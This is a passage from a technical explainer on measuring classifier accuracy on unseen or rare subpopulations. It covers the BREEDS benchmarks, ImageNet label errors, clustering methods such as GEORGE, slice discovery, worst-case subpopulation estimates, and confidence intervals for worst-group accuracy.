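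The 12 images came from the source subclasses in a control condition and from the target subclasses otherwise. Workers were only slightly less accurate on the target images, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the confidence interval. They also did better on these tasks than on equivalent ones built from the unrepaired WordNet groupings, even with source images. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the two halves of each superclass look alike to people, which makes it reasonable to expect a model to generalize from one to the other.

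The study is good evidence that the superclasses are visually coherent, but weaker evidence about how well people generalise from examples. Workers can still recognise foxes when the word "fox" is hidden, and most had probably seen red foxes before the experiment. With only two options, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and many random pairs, such as foxes and crabs, are easy to tell apart.

To compare the networks with the workers, Santurkar and colleagues also scored the networks on pairs of superclasses, counting the one with the higher predicted probability as the network's answer. The best network, a DenseNet-121, was more accurate than the workers on source images but less accurate on target images. All other BREEDS accuracies are for choosing among 13 to 30 superclasses, so they can't be compared with the human figures.

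### How far accuracy falls

Santurkar and colleagues trained six image networks of different sizes on the source domain with standard training, making 300 passes through the data for the two Entity tasks and 450 for the other two. The results below are for ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network. Relative accuracy is target accuracy divided by source accuracy.

| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Relative accuracy | Target accuracy after last-layer retraining |
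|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 47.5% | 76.6% |

The network's accuracy drops by 29 to 46 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals on target accuracy range from ±1.2 points on the Entity tasks to ±2.4 on Living-17, so sampling error can't account for the drops. Santurkar and colleagues warn against comparing the tasks with one another. Narrower superclasses make the shift smaller because their subclasses are more closely related, but the tasks also differ in how many superclasses they have and how many training images each superclass has.

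Last-layer retraining keeps the features the network learned from the source subclasses and refits only its final linear classifier, using training images from the target subclasses. This recovered 81% of the accuracy lost on the target subclasses in Living-17, 75% in Non-living-26, 69% in Entity-30 and 58% in Entity-13. Much of the information needed to recognise a target subclass, such as red fox, was therefore already in the features, but the original final layer made poor use of it. Networks trained from the start on the target subclasses did better still, so the features also lacked some useful information.

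The accuracies after retraining the last layer are diagnostic and don't measure performance on unseen groups, because that layer has trained on about 1,300 images of each target subclass. They are also slightly inflated, because Santurkar and colleagues tried 13 learning rates for the retraining and kept the one with the best test accuracy.

Across the six networks, those with higher source accuracy usually kept a larger fraction of it on the target domain. But a bigger network may barely improve target accuracy. ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 both score 58.2% on the Living-17 target domain, and they score 41.9% and 41.8% on the Non-living-26 one. After last-layer retraining, ResNet-50 is ahead by 2.6 to 4.6 points on every task, because it had learned better features that had little effect on its target accuracy before retraining.

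### Changes to training, and relative accuracy

Santurkar and colleagues also tested four existing ways of training that aim to make networks less sensitive to altered images:

- Adversarial training adds small changes to each training image, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible.
- Erase noise blanks out a random block of the image.
- Gaussian noise adds random variation to every pixel.
- Stylised training uses a version of the images with altered textures, to push the network towards relying on shape.

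The idea was that a network deprived of some easy cues might learn others that carry over better to new subclasses.

None of them helped much. Erase noise raised ResNet-18's target accuracy on Living-17 from 58.2% to 59.6% and on Non-living-26 from 41.9% to 43.2%, but changed its accuracy on Entity-30 by only 0.02 points. These gains are smaller than the confidence intervals, and with ResNet-34 erase noise slightly lowered accuracy on both Entity tasks. Stylised images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on Living-17 to 79.2% on the source domain and 44.0% on the target domain, which suggests that texture is a useful cue for these categories. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by about as much.

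Adversarial training gave mixed results. With ResNet-50 and the weaker of two settings, it lowered target accuracy on Living-17 from 58.2% to 56.0%, but after last-layer retraining the adversarially trained network reached 87.2%, compared with 86.0% for the standard network. ResNet-50 showed this improvement after retraining on all four tasks, whereas every adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored lower than the standard one after retraining. Santurkar and colleagues present better features as a benefit of adversarial training, but their results support this only for ResNet-50.

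The BREEDS paper compares these methods mainly by relative accuracy, which is target accuracy divided by source accuracy, because a method that changes source accuracy would otherwise be hard to judge. This ratio can rise without any gain on the target domain. On Entity-30, the stronger adversarial setting left ResNet-50's target accuracy almost unchanged (51.0%, against 51.2% for standard training) but cut its source accuracy from 89.3% to 86.6%, so relative accuracy rose from 57.3% to 58.9%. Evaluators who report relative accuracy should therefore also report source and target accuracy.

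### How much the split matters

Santurkar and colleagues also tried two alternatives to the random split in step 3. In the easier one, the source and target subclasses share a close parent in the tree. In the harder one, they lie far apart, as if all the training mammals were cats and all the test mammals were whales. Networks did equally well on the source domain with every split, but their target accuracy varied a great deal and was lowest for the harder splits. After last-layer retraining, the differences between splits largely disappeared.

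Accuracy also varies between random splits. Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, kept Living-17's training subclasses and made two new target sets by swapping in other ImageNet classes where possible (the wolves stayed the same because ImageNet had no unused ones). A ResNet-18 with standard training scored 57.0% on the original target set and 53.5% and 53.0% on the new ones.

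Santurkar and colleagues also built a smaller dataset of ten categories, each with three source and three target subclasses, then swapped the source and target halves. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell 35 points in one direction, from 84.8% to 49.5%, and 22 points in the other, from 77.7% to 55.5%. The researchers had expected random splits to give tasks of comparable difficulty. Difficulty should even out over many splits, but a single split can be hard. The reported confidence intervals reflect the choice of test images within fixed subclasses, not the choice of split. Since a program does the splitting, an evaluator can run several splits and report the spread.

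Mukherjee and colleagues tried to improve on standard training by teaching the network the class hierarchy. They gave the network an output for each level, so that it predicts something like "mammal", then "carnivore", then "dog". An image contributes to the loss at one level only if the network has classified it correctly at all the levels above.

On Living-17, this raised target accuracy from 57.0% to 60.5%, averaged over five training runs. On the two new target sets it scored 56.6% and 55.6%, both about 3 points above standard training. The choice of target subclasses changed the scores as much as the method did, but the method beat standard training on all three sets. On Non-living-26 the gain was under a point (42.1% to 42.9%), and source accuracy fell by about the same amount. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that in a deeper tree fewer images reach the last output, so that output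 trains on less data.

They also measured how bad the mistakes were, using a score they call the catastrophic coefficient. For each test image, count the steps along the tree from the true category to the predicted one (zero if the answer is right), and average over all images:

$$\mathrm{Cat}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k$$

Confusing two categories with the same parent counts as two steps, and the worst mistake in Living-17 counts as six. Their method lowered the average distance by about 11% compared with standard training. The measure is useful when calling a fox a wolf matters less than calling it a crab, because accuracy counts both errors equally. However, it favours methods trained on the same tree used to measure the distances.

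Mukherjee and colleagues also point to other methods that train on target images without their labels. These methods have an easier task because the model has already trained on images from the target subclasses, so their scores don't belong in the same ranking as those of methods that don't use target images.

### Average target accuracy and the worst superclass

BREEDS scores are averages over all target images, so they can hide a superclass whose unseen subpopulations the model fails to recognize, just as average accuracy can hide errors on waterbirds on land. Santurkar and colleagues found that accuracy was fairly even across superclasses on the source domain, but that the drop on the target domain varied widely. They suggest that some superclasses are broader than others, or that networks are more sensitive to the shift in some superclasses.

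Yang and colleagues included Living-17 in SubpopBench, which reports worst-group accuracy. Living-17 has no attribute apart from the subclass, and the target subclasses never occur in training, so the groups they score are the 17 superclasses. Their summary of worst-group results lists 27.7% for standard training on Living-17, but in their detailed results 27.7% is the average accuracy on the target domain, and the worst superclass scores 5.7%. The summary entries for all 17 methods match the averages.

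Guessing among 17 equally common superclasses would be right 5.9% of the time, so the network did no better than chance on its worst superclass. On average it did almost five times better than chance. Average accuracy is more useful for choosing between two networks for general use, while worst-superclass accuracy is more useful when every category has to work. Worst-superclass accuracy is noisier because it is measured on 100 test images, so one more correct answer raises it by a percentage point.

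Neither figure is comparable with the 58.2% in BREEDS, even though both teams trained ResNet-50 from scratch. Yang and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.01, while Santurkar and colleagues trained for about 155,000 steps, starting from a learning rate of 0.1. The shorter training and lower learning rate are the most likely reason the average is 30 points lower. Anyone who quotes a Living-17 score should state how long the network trained and which accuracy the score measures.

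The other methods in SubpopBench made little difference on Living-17. Their average target accuracies ran from 24.3% to 33.1%, and their highest worst-superclass accuracy was 9.3%. Three methods that weight examples by how common their class is gave the same results as standard training, because all 17 superclasses have the same number of training images and so received equal weights.

### Are the target groups really unseen?

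The target subclasses are new to the model only if its pretraining data also excluded them. A network pretrained on all of ImageNet has already trained on red foxes, so Yang and colleagues trained from scratch on Living-17 but used pretrained networks for their other image datasets.

A second problem is that some ImageNet classes are close to synonyms. In Non-living-26, the "digital computer" superclass has laptops in the source domain and notebooks in the target domain, and few people could say how the two differ. In Entity-13, the "produce" superclass has "corn" in the source domain and "ear" in the target domain, and ImageNet's pictures of ears are mostly ears of corn. A model tested on these target subclasses has in effect already seen them in training.

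Wrong labels are harder to spot. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 specialists in animal identification to check the 13,450 ImageNet validation images in the 269 wild-animal classes. Two or three specialists independently checked each image in most classes, and a label counted as correct if the vote was tied. Even so, 12.3% of the images were wrongly labelled, including 7% of the bird images and 27% of the reptile images. BREEDS tests its wild-animal subclasses on these images.

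The "kit fox" class is among the worst labeled. The kit fox is a species, *Vulpes macrotis*, but "kit" also means a young fox of any species, and 92% of the images in the class show young foxes of other species. As a result, about 46 of the 100 target images for the Living-17 superclass "fox" show a species other than the one on their subclass label, so the superclass does not test what its subclass list suggests.

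What this does to the score depends on the species, which Luccioni and Rolnick don't give:

- If the cubs are red foxes, they belong to the target domain's other subclass. They are still unseen, and the test covers one new species where it claims two.
- If they belong to a species outside all four subclasses, they are also still unseen.
- If they are grey or Arctic foxes, the network has trained on their species, and the target score is too high.

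In the unlikely case that all 46 leaked images were grey or Arctic foxes, and the network recognised them at its source accuracy of 92.4% instead of 58.2%, the leak would inflate accuracy on "fox" by about 16 points and the Living-17 average by less than one point. Leaked images therefore matter far more for scoring single superclasses, or picking out the worst of them, than for reporting the average.

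Two other target subclasses in Living-17 are on Luccioni and Rolnick's list of the ten worst classes. They judged 96% of the "rock crab" images and 62% of the "mud turtle" images to be mislabeled. Together with the kit foxes, this makes 125 of the 1,700 target images, or 7.4%, and any errors in the other target subclasses would add to that. Unlike the fox images, some crab and turtle images may also have the wrong superclass label. If a "rock crab" image shows an animal that isn't a crab, a network that classifies it correctly is marked wrong.

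The source subclasses may also contain mislabelled images. Living-17's source subclasses include "night snake", where 82% of the validation images are wrong, and Entity-30's include "black-footed ferret", where 98% are wrong because nearly all of them show domestic ferrets. A domestic ferret is also a carnivore, so the superclass label is still correct. Luccioni and Rolnick checked only validation images, but the training images probably have similar errors, since ImageNet's makers collected and labelled both in the same way. If so, the list of source subclasses doesn't reliably show what the network was trained on. Some of its "grey foxes" could be red foxes, for example. To be sure that a group is unseen, an evaluator would have to check the source training images as well, and for domestic dogs and cats, which Luccioni and Rolnick left out, the test images too.

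## Deciding which groups to measure

A worst-group accuracy depends on the list of groups as well as on the classifier. If an evaluator splits one group into smaller ones, the score can fall or stay the same, but it can't rise. This is because a group's accuracy is the average of its parts' accuracies, weighted by size. Write $w_h$ for the share of group g that falls in part h:

$$a_g=\sum_h w_h a_h\ \ge\ \min_h a_h$$

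When a group is split, at least one part scores no higher than the whole group, so splitting groups can't raise worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, for instance, the worst-group accuracy of a classifier that uses only the background drops from 95.0% to 0% when groups are defined by both label and background instead of label alone. If every image were its own group, any classifier that made a single mistake would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%. If one set of groups divides the data by gender and another divides it by age, either can give the lower score.

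BREEDS takes its groups from ImageNet's classes. With most other data, the evaluator has to name the groups in advance, search for them, or work without a list of groups.

### Groups chosen from prior knowledge

Sagawa and colleagues picked background, gender and negation because earlier research had linked each of them to errors or to biased data. The groups also depend on the rule for recording each attribute. In MultiNLI, they counted a negation only if the second sentence contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A second sentence negated with "not" or "didn't" is therefore grouped with the examples without negation, unless it also contains one of those four words.

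Sagawa and colleagues also tested training with an inexact list of groups. On CelebA, they replaced the "male" attribute with the related attribute "wearing lipstick" and added four attributes that were not spurious (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). Five yes-or-no attributes and a yes-or-no label make $2^6=64$ groups. They trained a network with Group DRO on these 64 groups and scored it on the original four groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for Group DRO trained on the true groups and 37.8% for standard training. Training on the inexact groups therefore achieved 84% of the gain from training on the true ones. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show which one caused the remaining loss.

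This is good news for training, but an inexact list of groups can do more damage in evaluation. Suppose that a fifth of the 2,480 blond women in the CelebA test set and all of the 180 blond men wear no lipstick, and that a classifier correctly classifies 90% of the blond women and 40% of the blond men. The group "blond, no lipstick" then holds 496 women and 180 men, and the classifier's accuracy on it is 77%. An evaluator who grouped by lipstick would miss the 40% accuracy on blond men that grouping by gender would reveal. The mixed group is still useful in training because blond men make up 27% of it but only 7% of all blond people, so giving the group more weight also gives them more weight.

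### Groups nobody labelled

Prior knowledge doesn't help if nobody has noticed the attribute that matters. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues studied this problem in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020). They call it hidden stratification, a term they credit to work on medical imaging by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. The group where the model fails has no label of its own, as when a model consistently classifies a rare, dangerous kind of abnormal lesion as benign.

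Their own medical example uses ISIC, a public archive of skin-lesion photographs that a network must classify as benign or malignant. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network gives a random malignant image a higher malignancy score than a random benign one. Standard training gave an AUROC of 0.956. But 48% of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, and all of these came from a single collection. AUROC fell to 0.920 when the benign images were limited to those without a patch, and to 0.872 when they were limited to those that had needed a biopsy to diagnose.

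The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of benign image, weighted by how common each kind is, so the network must have scored above 0.99 on the images with patches. Nearly half of the benign images were easy to classify for a reason unrelated to disease. Sohoni and colleagues warn that a clinic using one decision threshold for all images could miss cancers. Their figures are more direct evidence of false alarms, because they compare different benign lesions with the same malignant ones.

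Sohoni and colleagues could check these numbers because the archive's metadata recorded the source and the method of diagnosis. Their method, GEORGE, is meant for data without such records and relies on an earlier finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that networks trained on broad labels often separate the unlabelled subclasses internally. The method also has a logical basis, because a network's answer is a fixed function of its features, the numbers it computes just before the final layer. If two subclasses had the same distribution of features, the network would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means that the features differ, and the larger the difference in accuracy, the easier the subclasses are to tell apart.

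GEORGE looks for the subclasses as follows.

1. Train a network on the broad labels with standard training and record its features for every example.
2. Compress the features to one or two dimensions. One option is UMAP, a general technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Another is to keep only the "loss component", which measures how far an example lies on one side of the decision boundary.
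3. Within each label, fit between 2 and 10 clusters. Keep the number with the best silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one.
4. Split each cluster into five, and keep any piece that has a better silhouette score than before and isn't too small. This step recovers small clusters, which are often the rare subclasses.
5. Measure accuracy within each cluster and take the lowest value as an estimate of worst-group accuracy.

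Sohoni and colleagues compared that estimate with the true worst-group accuracy for networks trained in the standard way. In their digit task, a network classifies handwritten digits as below five or not, using a dataset from which they had removed 95% of the eights.

| | Waterbirds | Digits | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 97.3% | 98.2% | 95.7% |
| Lowest accuracy in any cluster | 76.8% | 92.3% | 59.1% |
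| True worst-group accuracy | 63.3% | 93.9% | 41.1% |

In all three cases, the cluster estimate is much closer to the truth than the average is, and it would have alerted an evaluator to a problem. But it is 13.5 points too high on Waterbirds and 18 points too high on CelebA. In every run on Waterbirds, one cluster contained at least 95% of the waterbirds on land, but Sohoni and colleagues report a precision threshold of only 15% for it. Up to 85% of that cluster could therefore be waterbirds on water, which the network usually classifies correctly. When they scored the test set without reweighting it to the training proportions, waterbirds on land made up half of all waterbirds, and the estimate came within 2 points of the truth. The cluster estimate is more inflated when the group is rarer in the evaluation data.

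On the digits, the estimate was slightly too low because the clusters revealed a weak group that was missing from the official list. In 60% of runs, GEORGE split the sevens into two styles, one with a bar through the stem, and accuracy on the barred sevens was below 90%. On ISIC, 60% of runs split the benign images without patches into two clusters. In one cluster, 77% of the images had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in the other.

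Sohoni and colleagues then trained a second network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups. True worst-group accuracy rose to 76.2% on Waterbirds and 52.4% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 85.9% for Group DRO with the true groups. Clusters used as training groups are a poor test of the resulting network, since the lowest cluster accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 93.5%, 17 points above the true worst-group accuracy.

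Clustering also fails under some conditions that an evaluator might not notice:

- **The features may not separate the groups.** On CelebA, the clusters matched the true groups badly. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose to 86.0%. On the other datasets BiT did worse, and on the digits its clusters never isolated the eights. The silhouette score favoured the standard features even on CelebA, so someone without group labels would have chosen the wrong ones.
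- **The network may have the wrong architecture.** A small convolutional network separated the digits well, but a fully connected one did not.
- **There may be too many clusters.** With 5 clusters per label on the digits, retraining gave a worst-group accuracy of 96.3%, but with 100 clusters it gave 90.8%. Very small clusters also make the estimate pessimistic and unstable.
- **There may be too many wrong labels.** GEORGE still helped when Sohoni and colleagues corrupted some labels, provided that each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest subclass had examples.

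Waterbirds probably violates that last condition. The three landbird species labeled as waterbirds account for roughly 70 training images, more than the 56 images of waterbirds on land. A cluster of images labeled as waterbirds that the network classifies as landbirds could contain towhees as easily as gulls in a forest.

### Searching for error slices

Researchers also call a subset of the data a "slice", and the search for subsets where a model does badly "slice discovery". *BehaviorBox* (2025) says the field first used metadata to find slices, which works only if someone has recorded the right categories, and then moved to clustering learned features with methods such as GEORGE.

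Metadata searches handle intersections of attributes by trying the combinations. Intersections matter because breakdowns by a single attribute can hide large differences in error. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% on young women and old men, and 25% on old women and young men, with all four groups the same size. The error rate is then 15% for each age group and each gender. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. CelebA has only 202,599 photographs, but its 40 yes-or-no attributes allow about a trillion combinations. SliceTeller, a method that *CASPER* (2026) reviews, considers only combinations that occur often enough in the data and then removes redundant ones. The minimum frequency keeps the search manageable but excludes the rarest groups.

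Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, aim to explain slices as well as find them. Their method works on a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. For each validation error, they change one predicted concept at a time to see which concepts most affect the answer. They then cluster the errors by their values on those concepts, and describe each cluster by the concepts that most determine membership. They report that this recovers known failures better than earlier methods do. The method requires a model with this architecture and concept labels to train it.

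Because some clusters of errors are just noise, Konforti and colleagues rank them:

$$\mathrm{SI}=\rho\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{MC}+\frac{1+\mathrm{SC}}{2}\right)$$

MC is 1 if all the examples in a slice received the same wrong answer, and 0 if the wrong answers are spread evenly over the labels. SC measures how close the examples lie to the centre of the slice, and ρ reduces the score of very small slices. The ranking filters out scattered errors but not consistent labelling mistakes. For example, a set of towhees labelled as waterbirds would rank high because they look alike and would all receive the answer "landbird".

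A slice made only of errors also has no useful accuracy, since the model is wrong about every example in it. To turn "dark skin, irregular border" into a group, an evaluator has to collect all the examples that fit the description, including those the model got right. These should be new examples, because the model's accuracy on a slice chosen for its errors will look worse than it is on the data used to find the slice. *GH-ESD* (2025), which looks for slices in object detection and segmentation, tests each candidate statistically. It also notes that slice-discovery methods are tested mainly on simplified spurious correlations such as those in Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++. Finding waterbirds on land, a group researchers already knew about, is only indirect evidence that a method would find an unknown one.

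### Every subpopulation above a given size

An evaluator can also avoid listing groups and set a minimum size instead. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, ask how high a model's average loss can get on any subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the data. The evaluator chooses the share, s, and the attributes, Z, that may define a subpopulation, such as age, race and region. Write μ(Z) for the average loss of examples with attributes Z. The quantity to estimate is

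$$W_s=\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}[\mu(Z)]$$

where Q runs over all subpopulations with a share of at least s. There are infinitely many of these, but finding the worst one is easy. Sort the data by μ(Z), start from the highest loss, and stop on reaching a share of s. Replacing any of these examples with others would bring in loss that is no higher, and so would making the subpopulation bigger.

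Take the invented classifier with error rates of 1%, 20%, 40% and 5% on the four Waterbirds groups, whose training shares are 73.0%, 3.8%, 1.2% and 22.0%. Let Z be the label and background, and let the minimum share be 5%. Waterbirds on land fill 1.2% and landbirds on water the remaining 3.8%, so the worst average error is

$$W_{0.05}=\frac{1.2\times 40\%+3.8\times 20\%}{5.0}=24.8\%$$

| Minimum share | Worst average error |
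|---|---|
| 1% | 40.0% |
| 5% | 24.8% |
| 10% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 3.1% |

If the minimum subpopulation share is set at 1%, the worst-case error is the error on the worst group, and at 100% it is the ordinary average error. An evaluator can also set the highest acceptable error and find the smallest share at which the model still meets it. For example, the model may have an error of at most 15% on every subpopulation with a share of at least 9.9%. Li and colleagues call this minimum share a certificate of robustness, and a lower share means a more robust model.

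The calculation is harder when Z includes continuous attributes or many attributes, because few examples share exactly the same values. Li and colleagues can observe each example's loss but not the average loss of others like it, so they estimate that average with a second model.

1. Split the evaluation data into two parts, neither of which the classifier saw in training.
2. On the first part, train a model to predict the classifier's loss from Z.
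3. On the second part, use it to predict the loss for each example, and average the highest predictions until they cover a share of s.
4. Correct for prediction errors. For the examples in that worst share, compare actual with predicted losses and add the average difference to the estimate.
5. Swap the parts, repeat, and average the results.

The second model prevents the method from just selecting the misclassified examples. If Z contained the whole input and the label, the evaluator could pick out every mistake, and every classifier with 5% error would have a 5% subpopulation on which it was always wrong. Restricting Z to a few meaningful attributes limits the method to failures that those attributes can predict.

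Li and colleagues tried this on dosage predictions for warfarin, a blood thinner, using records of 4,788 patients. Errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone. They suggest setting the minimum share to the size of the smallest group that must have good results. If the model has to work for patients of every race aged 50 or over, the smallest such group is 5% of the data. They used all the patient features as Z and found that the loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average. Linear regression did about as well on the worst 5% as three models that were more flexible or more regularised.

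Their other test used satellite photographs, which a classifier must sort into 62 types of land use. They compared four networks on images from 2003 to 2013. Three had an accuracy of 61%, and the fourth, at 59%, had the lowest average loss. One of the other three, based on CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text, had the lowest worst-case loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based network was the most accurate, at 56% compared with 51% to 53% for the others. It was also the most accurate on images from Africa, where all four did worst, at 38% compared with 31% to 33%. Choosing by worst-case loss would therefore have selected the best network for the later images without using any of them, but this is a single choice among four, and the CLIP-based network also had a very different kind of pretraining.

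### Cost, missed groups and noise

| Source of groups | Cost | How it misses a group | How noise gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Group labels for every test example | Nobody thought of the attribute, or the recorded attribute is only a rough substitute | A few wrong labels can fill a rare group |
| Clusters and error slices | Training or running a network, clustering, and looking at the results | The features don't separate the group, or its cluster consists mostly of easier examples | Consistently mislabelled examples form a cluster of their own |
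| Minimum size | Recorded attributes, enough evaluation data, and a second model | The group is smaller than the minimum, or the attributes don't describe it | Overly detailed attributes pick out individual mistakes |

Choosing groups takes modest computing time. GEORGE's clustering took between one minute on Waterbirds and 46 minutes on CelebA. People do most of the work, either by labelling examples or by deciding what the examples in a cluster have in common.

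A named list of groups is the best basis for comparing models because it stays fixed. Clusters change with the network that supplied the features, so two teams that each cluster their own model's features will report scores on different groups. Measuring the worst subpopulation above a minimum size avoids this problem if both teams use the same data, minimum and attributes, but it can dilute a small group. Blond men are 0.9% of the CelebA test set, so with a 5% minimum, most of the worst subpopulation would be other people.

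Methods that don't need a list of groups are most useful for improving an existing list. An evaluator can cluster the model's errors, look at a few dozen images from each cluster, and discard the clusters that turn out to be wrong labels. If a cluster suggests a real attribute, such as a coloured patch beside a lesion, the next step is to label that attribute across the whole test set, including the images the model got right. The attribute then goes on the list, preferably with new test examples to confirm the failure. Adding every intersection of attributes would leave many groups with only a handful of examples, where a low score may be due to chance. It is better to add only the intersections where there is a specific reason to expect poor accuracy, such as age combined with race in the warfarin data.

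## Computing and reporting worst-group accuracy

Once an evaluator has settled on a list of groups, computing worst-group accuracy takes only a few lines of code.

1. Run the classifier on every test example, giving it the input without the group label, and save its answers.
2. Count the test examples in each group, $n_g$, and work out the group's accuracy, $a_g$.
3. Take the smallest $a_g$ and write down which group it came from.
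4. Work out an interval for that score, and report it with the accuracy and size of every group.

It matters which group is reported as worst, because the worst group can change when training changes. Sagawa and colleagues tried a version of Group DRO that favours small groups by an adjustable amount. At a high setting, accuracy improved for waterbirds on land but fell for landbirds on land. A developer who tracked only the group that was worst at the start would miss that drop.

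### Which average?

Papers usually report an average next to the worst-group accuracy, but they compute the average in different ways. The table below lists a classifier's hypothetical accuracy on each of the four Waterbirds groups, along with each group's weight in three kinds of average.

| Group | Accuracy | Weight by training set | Weight by test set | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 99.5% | 73.0% | 38.9% | 25% |
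| landbird on water | 80% | 3.8% | 38.9% | 25% |
| waterbird on land | 60% | 1.2% | 11.1% | 25% |
| waterbird on water | 96% | 22.0% | 11.1% | 25% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **97.5%** | **87.1%** | **83.9%** |

The same set of answers gives averages almost 14 points apart, depending on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues report the training-weighted average, and Rudner and colleagues follow them. Unmodified standard evaluation code returns the raw test average, 87.1%. Yang and colleagues report both average accuracy and group-balanced accuracy, which they call adjusted accuracy. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports "mean group accuracy". In its simulation, the test groups are all the same size, so the raw and group-balanced averages are equal. There, TabPFN, a pretrained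 model for tabular data, scored about 66% on average and about 31% on its worst group when two majority groups made up 90% of its training data.

Yang and colleagues also report class-balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each label. On Waterbirds it equals group-balanced accuracy, because the test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds. On CelebA, a classifier that misclassifies every blond man and no one else has a class-balanced accuracy of 96.6% but a group-balanced accuracy of 75%.

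The choice of average also affects how much an improvement shows up. If the invented classifier rose from 60% to 90% on waterbirds on land, the training-weighted average would go up by 0.35 points, the raw test average by 3.3 and the group-balanced accuracy by 7.5. The training-weighted average is the right one for estimating performance on data like the training set, but it is a poor way to judge whether a method has fixed low accuracy on a rare group.

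### How precise is a score on 180 portraits?

The 180 blond men in the CelebA test set are a sample, and another 180 would give a somewhat different score. If the classifier's true accuracy on a group is $a$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_g}}$$

and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

| Smallest test group | Test examples | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
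|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men | 180 | ±7.3 points | ±4.4 points |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 642 | ±3.9 points | ±2.3 points |
| MultiNLI, entailment with a negation word | 886 | ±3.3 points | ±2.0 points |

Sagawa and colleagues report one standard error in brackets, so the 95% margin is about twice the bracketed figure. Their best Group DRO result on CelebA, 88.9% (2.3), corresponds to 160 correct answers out of 180. For small groups and scores near 100%, the Wilson interval is safer than the simple standard-error formula. With 20 correct out of 20, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 160 out of 180, the Wilson interval runs from 83.5% to 92.7%.

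These margins do not undermine the main finding about standard training, which Rudner and colleagues list at 46.9% on the worst CelebA group, about 40 points below the better methods. They do cast doubt on the differences among those better methods. In the same comparison, the strongest methods score between 88.3% and 90.2%, a range of about three and a half portraits. On Waterbirds, the top three results lie between 92.9% and 93.8%, a range of about six images. An evaluator would need about 3,460 portraits of blond men to get a margin of one point either way at 90% accuracy.

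Comparing two intervals by eye is too strict, however, because the classifiers are usually tested on the same images. A portrait that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference between their scores. Suppose two networks score 162 and 159 out of 180, with eight portraits that only the better network gets right and five that only the other does. The difference is 1.7 points with a margin of error of about 3.9, whereas treating the scores as independent would give a margin of 6.4. A small lead is still doubtful, because even if the better network gets right every portrait that the other does, it needs six more correct portraits, or 3.3 points, to pass a sign test at the 5% level.

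### Variation between training runs

Retraining a network with a different random seed changes its score, especially on rare groups. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran every setting five times, varying the order of the data, any subsampling and the starting values of the final layer. Just Train Twice, a method that retrains with extra copies of the examples a first network got wrong, scored 75.6% on the worst CelebA group with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its mean is about 66% to 85%. Group DRO had a standard deviation of 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA.

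Idrissi and colleagues then tested whether the differences between methods exceeded this variation. Among the four methods that train without group labels, they found a significant difference only on CivilComments, where one method did worse. Among the three that train with group labels, only Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI was significant. These ties show that a ranking based on one run per method would be mostly noise, but they don't show that the methods are equally good, because five runs can easily miss a real difference of two or three points.

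Some papers print a standard deviation after the ±, which describes the spread of single runs. Others print a standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the mean and shrinks as the number of runs grows. Idrissi and colleagues report 85.6 ± 2.3 for one method on CelebA. Rudner and colleagues report the same result as 85.6 ± 1.0, because they divided the standard deviation by the square root of five to match their own error bars. A reader who missed this would think the second measurement was more precise.

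Extra training runs also do little to reduce the uncertainty caused by a small test group. Rudner and colleagues trained their own method ten times and report a worst-group accuracy of 90.2 ± 0.3 on CelebA, where 0.3 is the standard error across runs. All ten networks were tested on the same 180 portraits. If they tend to misclassify the same ones, the margin of error for blond men in general is still close to 4 points.

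With several runs, the evaluator must also decide whether to take the minimum over groups or the mean over runs first. Suppose one run scores 84% on landbirds on water and 90% on waterbirds on land, and another run has these scores reversed. Averaging the worst score of each run gives 84%. Averaging each group's scores over the runs and then taking the minimum gives 87%. The first figure estimates a single trained network's accuracy on its worst group, which is what matters to someone who will deploy one network. The second identifies a group that the method consistently handles badly.

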